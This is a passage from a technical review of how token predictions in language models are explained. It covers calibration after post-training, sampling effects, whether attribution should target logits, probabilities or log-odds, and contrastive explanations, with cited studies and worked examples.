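| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

The two methods can often give different answers even when their accuracies are similar. Mistral 7B v0.1 has almost the same accuracy by both methods, but the chosen option differs for about one question in seven.

Sampling cannot explain these mismatches, because greedy decoding always emits the top token. If an option letter had been the top token, the reply would have started with it. In most mismatches the top token was presumably something else, such as "Sure", and the test compared letters that ranked below it. An instruction to start with a single letter reduced disagreement on the survey questions for most of the models. Adding a sample answer that read "Answer: C" made the largest Llama 2 model favour "C" as its first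 token about 85 per cent of the time, while its written answers stayed more evenly spread.

*Look at the Text* (2024) found that models' written answers were more robust than their first tokens to changes in the questions. The first token was about as robust only for Mistral, the one model in the study whose first tokens matched its written answers.

More recent models can put nearly all the probability on one token at the start of a reply. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that the chat version of Gemma 4 31B gave its top-ranked first token an average probability of 0.995 on grade-school maths problems, and the twentieth-ranked token about 0.0000003. Forcing the model to begin with each of the lower-ranked tokens in turn barely changed the share of correct solutions. But for the base version, which has had no chat training, the share fell from 70.0 per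 cent with the top token to 55.3 per cent with the twentieth.

An attribution for the chat model's first token would divide up a number close to 1 that has almost no bearing on whether the solution is right. (Gradient methods have an added difficulty here, because the softmax is nearly flat at such values.)

### The chance of being right

A model's probability for an answer can be treated as the chance that the answer is right only if the probability is calibrated. For example, of the answers to which a calibrated model assigns a probability of 70 per cent, about 70 per cent should be right.

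For classifiers with several labels, the usual test is confidence calibration. Let $c(X)$ be the predicted label for input $X$, $h(X)$ the probability reported for it and $Y$ the true label:

$$P\bigl(Y = c(X) \mid h(X)\bigr) = h(X)$$

Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, argue that this asks too little. Imagine that a classifier tells half of all patients that they have disease 1 with a probability of 0.6, and the other half that they have disease 2 with a probability of 0.6. It is right about 20 per cent of the first half and 100 per cent of the second. Overall it is right 60 per cent of the time, so it passes the test, but no patient has received a useful number. They propose top-label calibration, which must hold separately for each predicted label:

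$$P\bigl(Y = c(X) \mid h(X), c(X)\bigr) = h(X)$$

This difference occurs in real systems. On pictures where one image classifier's confidence was between 50 and 60 per cent, its average confidence was 54.5 per cent and its accuracy was close to that. But it was right only about 20 per cent of the time when it predicted one class and about 90 per cent when it predicted another.

A language model meets the definition if "Paris" comes next in 60 per cent of the cases where "Paris" is the top token at 0.60, and likewise for every other token. That would be hard to check, because Gupta and Ramdas worked with 10 and 100 classes, while a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens contains many that are rarely the most probable.

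A base model has learned only to predict the next token in a large collection of text, so the "right" token is the one that comes next in that text. *Full-ECE* (2024) accordingly defines token-level calibration as agreement between the model's probabilities and the frequencies in the corpus. The definition covers the whole vocabulary because sampling can pick any token.

The training method pushes base models towards this kind of calibration. Suppose that "Paris" comes next in a share $q$ of similar passages, and the model gives it a probability $p$. Training minimises the average negative log-probability of the token that actually came next. If we lump all other tokens together, that is

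$$L(p) = -q \log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $p = q$. If "Paris" follows in 70 per cent of such passages, the average loss is lowest when $p = 0.70$.

A probability that matches the text may still not match the world. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, use the example of a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. A model of text may give "heads" 0.80 if people write about heads more often than tails. A model trained to make the best single guess should give it 1, because always guessing heads is right most often. Someone who wants to know about the coin needs 0.60. The ideal probability of the same token therefore depends on the purpose, and a softmax output doesn't show which ideal it approximates. Wagner and Abend also cite a finding that language models lean towards describing bananas as green, presumably because people seldom write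 that a banana is yellow.

Post-training, the further training that turns a base model into a chat assistant, changes what the probabilities are trained to do. Much of it uses reinforcement learning, which rewards good replies. Suppose "Paris" is the right answer in 70 per cent of similar cases and "Lyon" in the other 30, and each right answer receives a reward of 1. A model that picks "Paris" with probability $p$ receives $0.7p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.4p$ on average. This average is highest at $p = 1$, so training pushes the model towards complete certainty in an answer that is wrong 30 per cent of the time. Wagner and Abend note that, in practice, developers limit this effect by adding a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model.

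Researchers noticed the damage early. A 2022 paper by Kadavath and colleagues and OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 are the usual references for two findings: base models are fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and post-training makes them worse. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured the same thing on newer open models. They sorted the answers to MMLU questions into ten bins by the probability that the model gave, and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

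$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{10} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

A perfectly calibrated model would have an error of zero. The table gives the error in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Calibration error, base | Accuracy, chat | Calibration error, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 6.6 | 69.1% | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 5.7 | 79.3% | 10.9 |
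| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 4.3 | 73.0% | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 4.0 | 83.2% | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 6.2 | 58.1% | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 10.3 | 74.5% | 24.5 |

Every model became more accurate and less well calibrated. The calibration error rose by 15.8 points on average, and 13.1 of those points appeared even when the researchers prompted the chat model without its chat format, so most of the increase came from the training and the rest from the format. The smaller version had the larger error in each family, but even the best chat model had a larger error than any of the base models. The measure pools the four option letters, so it cannot show that a model overrates "A" and underrates "D", which top-label calibration would show.

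In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) asked whether calibration extends from tokens to meanings. They sampled 50 answers per question, grouped them by meaning and treated the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Across more than 650 tests, nearly all base models that answered in a word or a sentence were well calibrated. Many chat models were poorly calibrated, and these were usually overconfident.

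The base version of one Mistral model and a version trained further on example replies were both better calibrated than a third version, which was also trained on human preferences. This suggests that the preference training harmed calibration, which fits the arithmetic above because training on example replies still minimises the log loss. Step-by-step reasoning also harmed the calibration of base models on maths, but by making them underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it made up well below 100 per cent of the samples.

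*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (September 2026) still describes the same decline after post-training. It adds a reason unrelated to the training algorithm. Most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so developers who aim for high scores end up rewarding guesses.

Wagner and Abend prefer to have the model state a probability in its reply. The evidence for this is mixed. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked the chat models for a percentage, calibration errors ran from 41 to 71 points, compared with 11 to 42 for the probabilities of the option letters. The comparison isn't quite fair, because they asked for a separate percentage for each option, including the wrong ones. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) notes that earlier studies disagree about which kind of confidence is better, and finds that the way of measuring can change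 which one does better even when the answers are identical.

An attribution can be accurate even if the model is badly calibrated. In the earlier ablation example, "France" contributed 0.40 to the probability of "Paris", whether or not answers given a probability of 0.60 are right 60 per cent of the time. But this doesn't mean that "France" made the answer 40 percentage points more likely to be true.

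### The token that actually appears

Under plain sampling, a top token with a probability of 0.35 is not chosen 65 per cent of the time. In the yes-or-no example, a user would see "No" in 35 per cent of replies and an affirmative answer in 55 per cent.

Changing the temperature can change which answer is more common. A temperature of 0.5 squares every probability and rescales the results to sum to one. The square of 0.35, the probability of "No", is 0.1225, and the squares of the three affirmatives' probabilities, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10, also add up to 0.1225. So at a temperature of 0.5 "No" is as common as the three affirmatives together, and at lower temperatures it is more common. With the same prompt and logits, most users get a yes at a temperature of 1, but all of them get a no with greedy decoding.

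Plain sampling is also less likely to pick the top token at every step when the reply is longer. If the top token had a probability of 0.9 at each of 20 steps, sampling would pick it every time in about 12 per cent of runs.

*Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2024) lists this among the field's open problems under the name "stochasticity". An attribution method computes fixed scores for a given token, but the token may come from a random draw. A different random seed may produce a different token, which changes the whole explanation. Two users who ask the same question can then get different explanations. A tool can avoid this by always explaining the top token, but one of the users may never have seen that token.

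Such differences are less troubling than they may seem, because the model computes the same probabilities for both users and the token is drawn afterwards. The prompt can explain why "Yep" had a probability of 0.10 but not why it was drawn, so no attribution to input words could account for the draw. The scores for "Yep" and "No" differ because they concern the probabilities of different tokens in the same distribution.

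Amara and colleagues suggest that explanations should reflect the probabilities of the $k$ most likely tokens instead of one sampled outcome. That would remove the dependence on the seed, as long as the prompt and the generated prefix stay the same. It would also produce $k$ sets of scores or require a rule for combining them into one.

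## Does it matter whether the logit, the probability or its logarithm is explained?

For any chosen token, one can explain its logit, probability, log-probability or log-odds, and the three software libraries described earlier differ in which of these they explain by default. Probability, log-probability and log-odds are one quantity on three scales, so each can be computed from either of the others. The logit is a separate quantity, because a token's probability depends on the logits of the whole vocabulary and not only on its own.

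### Three gradients for one token

Write $c$ for the token to explain. Taking the logarithm of the softmax gives

$$\log p_c = z_c - \log \sum_{j=1}^{V} e^{z_j}$$

The first term contributes the gradient $\nabla z_c$, where all gradients are with respect to the input embeddings. For the second term, the chain rule gives the sum of $e^{z_j} \nabla z_j$ over all tokens, divided by the sum of the exponentials. Since $e^{z_j}$ divided by that sum is $p_j$, the result is

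$$\nabla \log p_c = \nabla z_c - \sum_{j=1}^{V} p_j \nabla z_j$$

The term on the right is an average of every token's logit gradient, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. The gradient of a logarithm is the gradient of the quantity divided by the quantity itself, so multiplying by $p_c$ gives the gradient of the probability:

$$\nabla p_c = p_c \Bigl(\nabla z_c - \sum_{j=1}^{V} p_j \nabla z_j\Bigr)$$

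If a vocabulary has three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the softmax gives them probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If nudging one entry of a word's embedding raises the three logits at rates of 3, 1 and 0, the gradient of the top token's logit is 3. The gradient of its log-probability is 3 minus the average of the rates weighted by probability, which is 0.665 × 3 + 0.245 × 1 = 2.24, leaving 0.76. Multiplying this by 0.665 gives 0.51 for the gradient of the probability. The log-probability rises much more slowly than the logit because a larger top logit also makes the denominator of the softmax larger.

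For a given input, the gradients of the probability and the log-probability differ only by the factor $p_c$, which is the same for every word in the prompt. A plain gradient method therefore ranks the words identically for both. The logit's gradient can point in a different direction.

### Words that raise every logit

Keep the same three logits and imagine three words in the prompt. Removing word A lowers all three logits by 1. Removing word B lowers only the top token's logit by 1. Removing word C raises the second token's logit by 1 and leaves the other two alone. Ablation then gives these scores for the top token:

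| Number explained | Value with the full prompt | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.665 | 0 | 0.243 | 0.197 |
| Log-probability | −0.408 | 0 | 0.454 | 0.351 |
| Log-odds | 0.687 | 0 | 1 | 0.814 |

When the logit is the target, A and B get the same score. But removing A leaves the top token's probability at 0.665, because it shifts all logits equally and the shift cancels in the softmax. Removing B lowers the probability to 0.422. C gets a score of zero, although removing it strengthens the top token's closest rival and so lowers the top token's probability to 0.468.

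Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show how much freedom this leaves. They add the same function of the input, $g(x)$, to every logit of a classifier:

$$\tilde{z}_i(x) = z_i(x) + g(x), \qquad \nabla \tilde{z}_i(x) = \nabla z_i(x) + \nabla g(x)$$

Adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit leaves the probabilities and the training loss unchanged, but it changes every logit gradient by $\nabla g(x)$. Since $g$ can be any function, a model could in principle make the same predictions as an existing one while its logit explanations always highlight the first word of the prompt. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own".

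This proof shows what could happen, but trained networks seem to behave better than its worst case. On image classifiers, logit gradients tend to highlight sensible parts of the picture, and most of the paper tries to explain why. It proposes that the logits also act as a rough model of what the images in each class look like. To test this, Srinivas and Fleuret trained versions of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, and varied how closely this model fit the real images. The gradients became more orderly and more explanatory when the fit was closer, and less so when it was looser. If the hypothesis is right, a logit explanation may show what makes an input typical of its class, which may not be why the network chose that class over the others.

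A common fix is to subtract the average logit of the whole vocabulary from each logit. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) do this in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, whose method traces the credit for one token's logit back through models such as GPT-2 to the input words. They say the centred logit measures how much a part of the model raises the token's probability, because adding the same constant to every raw logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged.

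That is only partly true. In the three-token example, centring brings word A's score to zero. But centring subtracts a plain average, whereas the gradient of the log-probability subtracts a probability-weighted average. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, raising one rival's logit by 1 raises the plain average by only 0.000005, so word C would still score almost zero, even though removing it lowers the top token's probability by about 20 percentage points.

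### When the token is almost certain

A second difference appears when a token's probability is close to 1. Suppose a word affects only the logit of the token to explain. Setting $\nabla z_c$ to 1 and all other logit gradients to 0 in the formulas above gives $1 - p$ for the log-probability and $p(1-p)$ for the probability. For the log-odds, the softmax gives

$$\log \frac{p_c}{1 - p_c} = z_c - \log \sum_{j \neq c} e^{z_j}$$

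The sum leaves out the token's own logit, so the gradient with respect to that logit is always 1.

| Number explained | Gradient with respect to the token's own logit | At p = 0.01 | At p = 0.5 | At p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Probability | p(1 − p) | 0.0099 | 0.25 | 0.0099 |
| Log-probability | 1 − p | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Log-odds | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The probability responds less and less to the logit as it approaches 0 or 1, which is called saturation. A small change in the logit changes the probability about 25 times less at 0.99 than at 0.5. The chat version of Gemma 4 gives its first token an average probability of 0.995 on maths problems, and at that level the probability would change by only about 0.005 times the change in the logit. The log-probability avoids this problem for improbable tokens but not for near-certain ones. The log-odds avoids it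 at both ends and, unlike the raw logit, doesn't change when every logit moves by the same amount.

*Forbidden Facts* (2023), an investigation of Llama 2, measures the effects of interventions in log-odds because the log-probability barely changes when the probability is already close to 1. Raising the probability from 99 to 99.9999 per cent adds only 0.01 to the log-probability, although the model's logits must have changed a lot. The log-odds rise from 4.6 to 13.8. Log-odds are also easy to interpret, because multiplying the odds by a factor always adds the logarithm of that factor to the log-odds. A word with a score of 0.69 doubles the odds of the token, whether they were 1 to 100 or 100 to 1.

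The same change in log-odds can therefore be a large or small change in probability. If removing a word lowers the log-odds by 2, a token at 0.73 falls to 0.27, but one at 0.99 falls only to 0.93 and one at 0.01 falls to about 0.001. The small probability scores are still valid, since a reader who sees one reply will rarely notice the difference between 99 and 99.9999 per cent. Somebody who runs the same prompt a million times will notice it, because they can expect 10,000 exceptions at 99 per cent and only one at 99.9999.

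Within a single generation step, saturation shrinks the gradient scores of all the words by the same proportion, so their order does not change. It becomes a problem when someone adds up scores from several tokens of a reply. If one token has a probability of 0.5 and the next has 0.99, the probability gradient gives the second about a twenty-fifth of the weight of the first, however much the user cares about it.

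Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, measured how much damage this can do in a related problem. They attribute a model's answer to documents in its training data, not to words in the prompt, and they take gradients with respect to the model's weights. Methods of this kind usually start from the cross-entropy loss, which for one token is the negative log-probability. Its gradient is the gradient of the negative log-odds, $L_{\text{nlo}}$, times the familiar factor:

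$$\nabla L_{\text{CE}} = (1 - p)\,\nabla L_{\text{nlo}}$$

A token that the model predicts with near certainty therefore adds almost nothing to its document's score, even if that token states the fact in question.

Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, such as a made-up function that returns the same value for every input, so that they knew in advance which documents taught each fact. They then checked how many of those documents ranked highest. In one test with 50 documents per fact and an equal number of decoys, a simple gradient method found 1 per cent of the right documents with cross-entropy and 35 per cent with log-odds. Keeping only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens raised these figures to 30 and 100 per cent, so finding all the right documents in this test required both changes.

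In a test on an existing benchmark, the highest-ranked documents were removed and the model was retrained to measure how much factual accuracy it lost. The largest removal lowered accuracy by 40 per cent when a method called TRAK ranked the documents using log-odds, compared with 8 per cent for its standard version. The factor $1 - p$ is the same for input embeddings as for weights, because the chain rule passes through the same logits. The gains may well differ in size for a prompt, since it is much shorter than a training set and its words don't compete with thousands of irrelevant documents.

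### The dispute over image classifiers

Researchers who explain image classifiers have argued about this choice for years. In *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) mostly favor probabilities. One of their arguments is that two training runs could produce networks with identical predictions but very different logit gradients, and therefore different explanations.

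They also argue from how these networks are trained. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for a correctly classified picture depends only on the probability of the right class. The gradient of that probability is therefore enough to show how an input affects the loss, whereas an explanation based on logits would need the gradient of every logit.

Lerma and Lucas make an exception for methods that suffer from saturation, where they allow that logits may work better. One example is Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at an inner layer to mark the regions of a picture that mattered. They think Integrated Gradients should use probabilities because it collects gradients along a whole path, which are less likely to all be near zero.

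Lerma and Lucas also tried log-probabilities, though only in preliminary tests. In the example they show, Grad-CAM's pictures looked almost the same with probabilities and log-probabilities, while a variant that collects gradients along a path gave visibly different results. This is expected from the formulas above, because the two gradients are proportional at any one input, but the factor $p_c$ changes along a path.

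Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) tested the choice experimentally in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*. They retrained image classifiers to predict a chosen class whenever an image contains a small trigger pattern, so they knew which pixels an explanation should pick out. They measured how much of the trigger each of nine attribution methods found on three sets of images. They also checked whether replacing the highest-ranked pixels with those from the clean image removed the forced prediction.

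The results are nearly the opposite of what Lerma and Lucas advise. Plain gradient methods, Integrated Gradients and related methods located the trigger better when explaining logits, while Grad-CAM and a similar method did better with probabilities. Logits may work better for the first group because the trigger works in up to 100 per cent of cases, so the forced class presumably often has a probability close to 1. A path towards such a prediction can have long stretches where the probability gradient is tiny but the logit gradient is not.

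This is good evidence that logits can be useful in practice, but it doesn't remove the shift problem. It suggests that common shifts in these networks were too small to hide a planted cause. Yang and colleagues also found that the gap between logits and probabilities narrowed as the number of classes grew. If that trend continued to a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, the choice between them would hardly matter for language models.

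### Does the ranking of the words change in a language model?

For some methods, words rank the same whether the score uses probability, log-probability or log-odds. Ablating one word at a time compares each altered prompt with the same original, so a larger drop in probability is always a larger drop in the other two, though the gaps between scores differ. The ranking is also the same for plain gradients, as shown above. Only switching to or from the raw logit can change the order.

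Shapley values have no such guarantee, because they average changes that start from different probabilities. Suppose a prompt has three words. The token's probability is 0.10 with only the first word present, 0.01 with only the second, 0.50 with the first and third, and 0.70 with the second and third. For three features, the first word's Shapley value minus the second's is the average of the differences between them without and with the third word. In probabilities, that is the average of 0.09 and −0.20, or −0.055, so the second word ranks higher. In log-probabilities, it is the average of 2.30 and −0.34, or 0.98, so the first word ranks higher.

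For a similar reason, Integrated Gradients can rank the words differently for the probability and its logarithm. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 at the baseline to 0.60 with the real prompt, the log-probability has completed half of its rise when the probability reaches about 0.008, but the probability has completed only about 1 per cent of its own. A word that matters mainly on the early part of the path can therefore get a high score for the log-probability and almost none for the probability.

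Nguyen measured the effect in the May 2026 preprint that also reported the completeness failures described earlier. Nguyen applied Integrated Gradients to OLMoE-1B-7B, with all-zero embeddings as the baseline. The model answered the first 120 questions in the validation set of Natural Questions Open, a public collection of factual questions, using greedy decoding and at most 16 tokens per answer. Nguyen then explained the logit, the log-probability and the probability of the same generated tokens, keeping everything else fixed, and compared the resulting rankings of the words in the prompt.

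The comparison used the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. It also used the share of the five highest-ranked prompt tokens that two rankings have in common.

| Targets compared | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

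An overlap of 0.43 means that, on average, only about two of the five highest-ranked tokens were the same. These are large differences for a choice that many users leave to a default setting, and they are evidence against the idea that the choice stops mattering with a large vocabulary. The probability and its logarithm agreed least, which is surprising because they are the same quantity on different scales. The changing weight along the path could explain this, but the shift problem cannot, because neither target responds to a common shift in the logits.

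Given the completeness failures on this model, some of the disagreement between targets may also come from numerical error in the scores. Nguyen's comparison doesn't include a control for this, such as explaining the same target twice with different numbers of steps and measuring how far the correlation falls below 1. It also covers only one attribution method on short factual answers, so the exact correlations are unlikely to hold in other settings.

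Research on the inner workings of language models gives some support to the general point. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the main technique. For example, a researcher runs a model on "The Colosseum is in", replaces some of its internal values with ones saved from a run on "The Louvre is in", and measures how the output shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris". Here too, the researcher has to choose which number to use to measure the shift.

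*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compares two such numbers in GPT-2 XL: the probability of the correct answer, and its logit minus the logit of an alternative answer, which cancels any shift common to both. The last token of the sentence's subject stood out much more when measured by probability. The paper's ratio for this was 4.33 for the probability and 1.22 for the logit difference under one way of corrupting the prompt, and 1.74 and 0.77 with random noise. The experiment patched internal layers rather than scoring input words, but the choice of number again changed which position looked important.

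*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), which studies how models answer multiple-choice questions, reports both logits and probabilities. Logits show when part of a model pushes an answer down, even if the answer's probability is near zero and barely changes. Probabilities help to distinguish a change in the answer's own logit from a shift in the logits of the whole vocabulary. When input words are ablated, reporting both takes little extra work, because one run on each altered prompt returns all the logits, from which the probabilities and their logarithms can be computed. Gradient methods need a separate backward pass for the logit. Users of a commercial interface that returns only log-probabilities for a few tokens cannot recover the raw logits.

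## How does explaining a token differ from explaining a classifier's label?

The choice between logits and probabilities comes up for both classifiers and language models, but a token is also harder to explain because it often answers several questions at once, while a classifier's label answers a question its designers chose in advance. A single set of scores that explain the token mixes the evidence for all of those questions.

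### Labels and tokens

Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023), in *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, trained models to sort short biographies into five medical occupations: psychologist, surgeon, nurse, dentist and physician. Asking why a model chose "nurse" fairly clearly means asking which words point to nursing rather than to the other four occupations. A language model, by contrast, chooses from tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. Nobody selected these tokens as possible answers to a particular question, and most are implausible at any given point in a text.

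Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, use the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". This one token determines the part of speech, verb form, topic and tone. "From" calls for a verb ending in "-ing", "dog" makes "barking" more likely than "crying", and "stop" suggests something unwelcome. An ordinary attribution combines all this evidence, so a high score for "from" may only mean that "bark" would have been ungrammatical.

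A classifier also makes only one decision, whereas a generator makes one at every token, and the one to explain may come anywhere in the reply. To study wrong answers from language models in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first had to find the token at which each answer went wrong. Four language models each proposed the earliest such token, and people then checked the cases in which at least two proposals agreed.

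Some tokens may have no informative explanation. Amara and colleagues call a next token explainable if some words in the input strongly influence its prediction, and they say that function words such as determiners often don't meet this condition. For example, few people would ask why "a" follows "My grandmother is". Amara and colleagues suggest letting users help choose which tokens to explain.

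A function word can have a good explanation if the question is why the model chose it over another function word. Yin and Neubig found that male names in the text helped GPT-2 predict "his" over other determiners, and that verbs such as "continue" and "lived" helped it predict "for" over other prepositions.

### A generator that answers with a label

A language model is most like a classifier when its instructions allow only "Positive" or "Negative" as a reply, as in the film-review example from Miglani and colleagues. The model had to classify the review "I really liked the movie, it had a captivating plot!" The four sample reviews in the prompt all had negative Shapley values for the answer "Positive".

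| Sample review | Its label | Score for "Positive" |
|---|---|---|
| Lukewarm about the film, critical of the cast | Negative | −0.0413 |
| Full of praise for the story | Positive | −0.2751 |
| Dismisses the film as time wasted | Negative | −0.2085 |
| Advises against seeing it | Negative | −0.0399 |

The scores sum to −0.565. If they are changes in log-probability, which is Captum's default, the four samples together cut the probability of "Positive" to 57 per cent of its value without them. The probability with the samples was then at most 0.57, which is low for such a favourable review.

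Miglani and colleagues don't report any scores for "Negative", so we can't conclude that every sample, even the favourable one, pushed the model towards that label. In a classifier with two labels, any probability that one label loses goes to the other, but in a language model it can also go to tokens that are not labels, such as "The" or a quotation mark.

Suppose the model gives "Positive" a probability of 0.90 and "Negative" 0.05 without the samples, and 0.51 and 0.03 with them (invented figures). The log-probability of "Positive" falls by 0.57, about as much as in the example, but "Positive" is still 17 times as probable as "Negative", compared with 18 times before. The samples would have made the model less likely to answer with a label, while hardly changing its judgement of the review. This is plausible because, in the published code, an arrow separates each sample review from its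 label, but the review to classify has no arrow after it.

The code also adds an introductory line whenever the prompt contains at least one sample. In the Shapley calculation, the effect of this line is assigned to whichever sample enters first, and each of the four samples enters first in a quarter of the orders. If the line alone lowered the log-probability by 0.16, every sample would receive −0.04 for it, which would fully account for the two smallest scores.

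The example shows only that adding this block of text made "Positive" less probable for one review, not that the samples made the model judge the film more negatively or that they would lower its accuracy. Three of the four samples are labelled "Negative", which might have made the model more likely to answer "Negative", but this wouldn't explain why the only positive sample has the largest negative score. Explaining how much more probable "Positive" is than "Negative" would at least separate a change in judgement from a change in format.

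### Why this token and not that one?

A contrastive explanation shows why the model favoured a target token over any chosen alternative, called the foil. Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to classifiers in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*. For example, the evidence that somebody is a dentist can depend on whether the alternative is an accountant or a surgeon. Yin and Neubig later extended the idea to language models because a token has many more alternatives than a classifier's label does.

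In their "barking" example, ordinary gradient-times-input gives the most credit to "from", the word just before the prediction. With "crying" as the foil, "dog" stands out, because dogs bark more often than they cry. With "walking" as the foil, "stop" stands out, because people more often want to stop a dog from barking than from walking.

Yin and Neubig adapt three attribution methods. Write $q(y \mid x)$ for the model's output for token $y$, such as its logit, with $y_t$ for the target and $y_f$ for the foil. Both gradient methods start from the gradient of the difference between the two outputs with respect to the embedding $x_i$ of input token $i$:

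$$g^*(x_i) = \nabla_{x_i}\bigl(q(y_t \mid x) - q(y_f \mid x)\bigr)$$

The contrastive gradient norm adds up the absolute values of this gradient's entries, and contrastive gradient-times-input multiplies the gradient with the embedding:

$$S^*_{GN}(x_i) = \lVert g^*(x_i) \rVert_1, \qquad S^*_{GI}(x_i) = g^*(x_i) \cdot x_i$$

Since the norm is never negative, it can't show which of the two tokens a word favours.

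The third method is a form of ablation that Yin and Neubig call input erasure. With $x_{\neg i}$ for the prompt after the embedding of token $i$ has become zero, it subtracts the foil's drop from the target's:

$$S^*_E(x_i) = \bigl[q(y_t \mid x) - q(y_t \mid x_{\neg i})\bigr] - \bigl[q(y_f \mid x) - q(y_f \mid x_{\neg i})\bigr]$$

Some invented logits show how this works.

| Word erased | Logit of "barking" | Logit of "crying" | Logit of "walking" | Ordinary score | Score against "crying" | Score against "walking" |
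|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 9 | 10 | | | |
| from | 6 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| dog | 8 | 8.5 | 7 | 4 | 3.5 | 1 |
| stop | 11 | 8.5 | 13 | 1 | 0.5 | 4 |

Erasing "from" lowers all three logits by 6, so the word has the highest ordinary score but no effect on either contrast. "Stop" has the lowest ordinary score, but it matters most in the contrast with "walking", because erasing it makes "walking" more likely and "barking" slightly less likely.

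A difference between two logits also has a simple meaning in probabilities, because both tokens share the same softmax denominator:

$$z_t - z_f = \log p_t - \log p_f = \log \frac{p_t}{p_f}$$

With the full prompt, the logit for "barking" is 3 higher than the logit for "crying", which makes "barking" about 20 times as probable. People who can only use a model through a company's interface can also calculate this difference if the interface returns log-probabilities for both tokens. Subtracting one log-probability from the other gives the logit difference, even though the logits remain unknown.

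However, the logit difference ignores every other token. If "barking" and "crying" both became a hundred times less probable because the model switched to another language, the difference between their logits would stay the same. A contrastive score describes a preference between two tokens, not how likely either is to appear.

### Tests on grammar and on people

Yin and Neubig tested whether contrastive explanations find the right words, using predictions for which they knew the evidence in advance. They used BLiMP, a collection of English sentence pairs that differ in one word and in which only one sentence is grammatical, such as "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and the same sentence with "herself". The evidence for "themselves" is "teenagers", so an explanation should rank "teenagers" highly. They wrote rules to mark the evidence in each sentence. They report testing five grammatical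 phenomena and 12 narrower sentence patterns, but their results list only 11 patterns.

They ran the test on GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-Neo, with 2.7 billion. One measure was the mean reciprocal rank. An explanation scores 1 if it ranks an evidence word first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third and so on, and the measure is the average of these scores over all sentences. The table gives some of the results for GPT-2, with random scores for comparison.

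| Example | Average distance of the evidence | Random | Gradient × input, ordinary | Gradient × input, contrastive | Erasure, ordinary | Erasure, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| teenagers … themselves | 2.90 | 0.741 | 0.497 | 0.860 | 0.728 | 0.951 |
| this mouse | 1.00 | 0.437 | 0.984 | 0.507 | 0.628 | 0.352 |
| those lucky guys | 2.05 | 0.406 | 0.354 | 0.482 | 0.583 | 0.680 |
| A sketch of lights doesn't | 3.94 | 0.494 | 0.369 | 0.631 | 0.434 | 0.502 |

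Averaged over all the patterns, the contrastive versions agreed with the evidence better than the ordinary ones in both models, and the ordinary ones sometimes did worse than random scores. The exception in the table is "this mouse", where the evidence is the word right before the prediction. Ordinary gradient-times-input was almost perfect there, but a rule that always picked the preceding word would do equally well. The contrastive versions did much worse, even though "this" is the only word that favours "mouse" over "mice". The advantage of the contrastive versions usually grew with the distance between the evidence and the prediction.

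Part of this advantage may depend on which output the ordinary explanations used. Yin and Neubig give the logit as an example of the output $q$, and a word such as "from" can raise the logits of many verbs at once. The gradient of the log-probability subtracts the probability-weighted average of all tokens' logit gradients, so it would remove much of that shared rise. Yin and Neubig did not test whether an ordinary explanation of the log-probability would have narrowed the gap.

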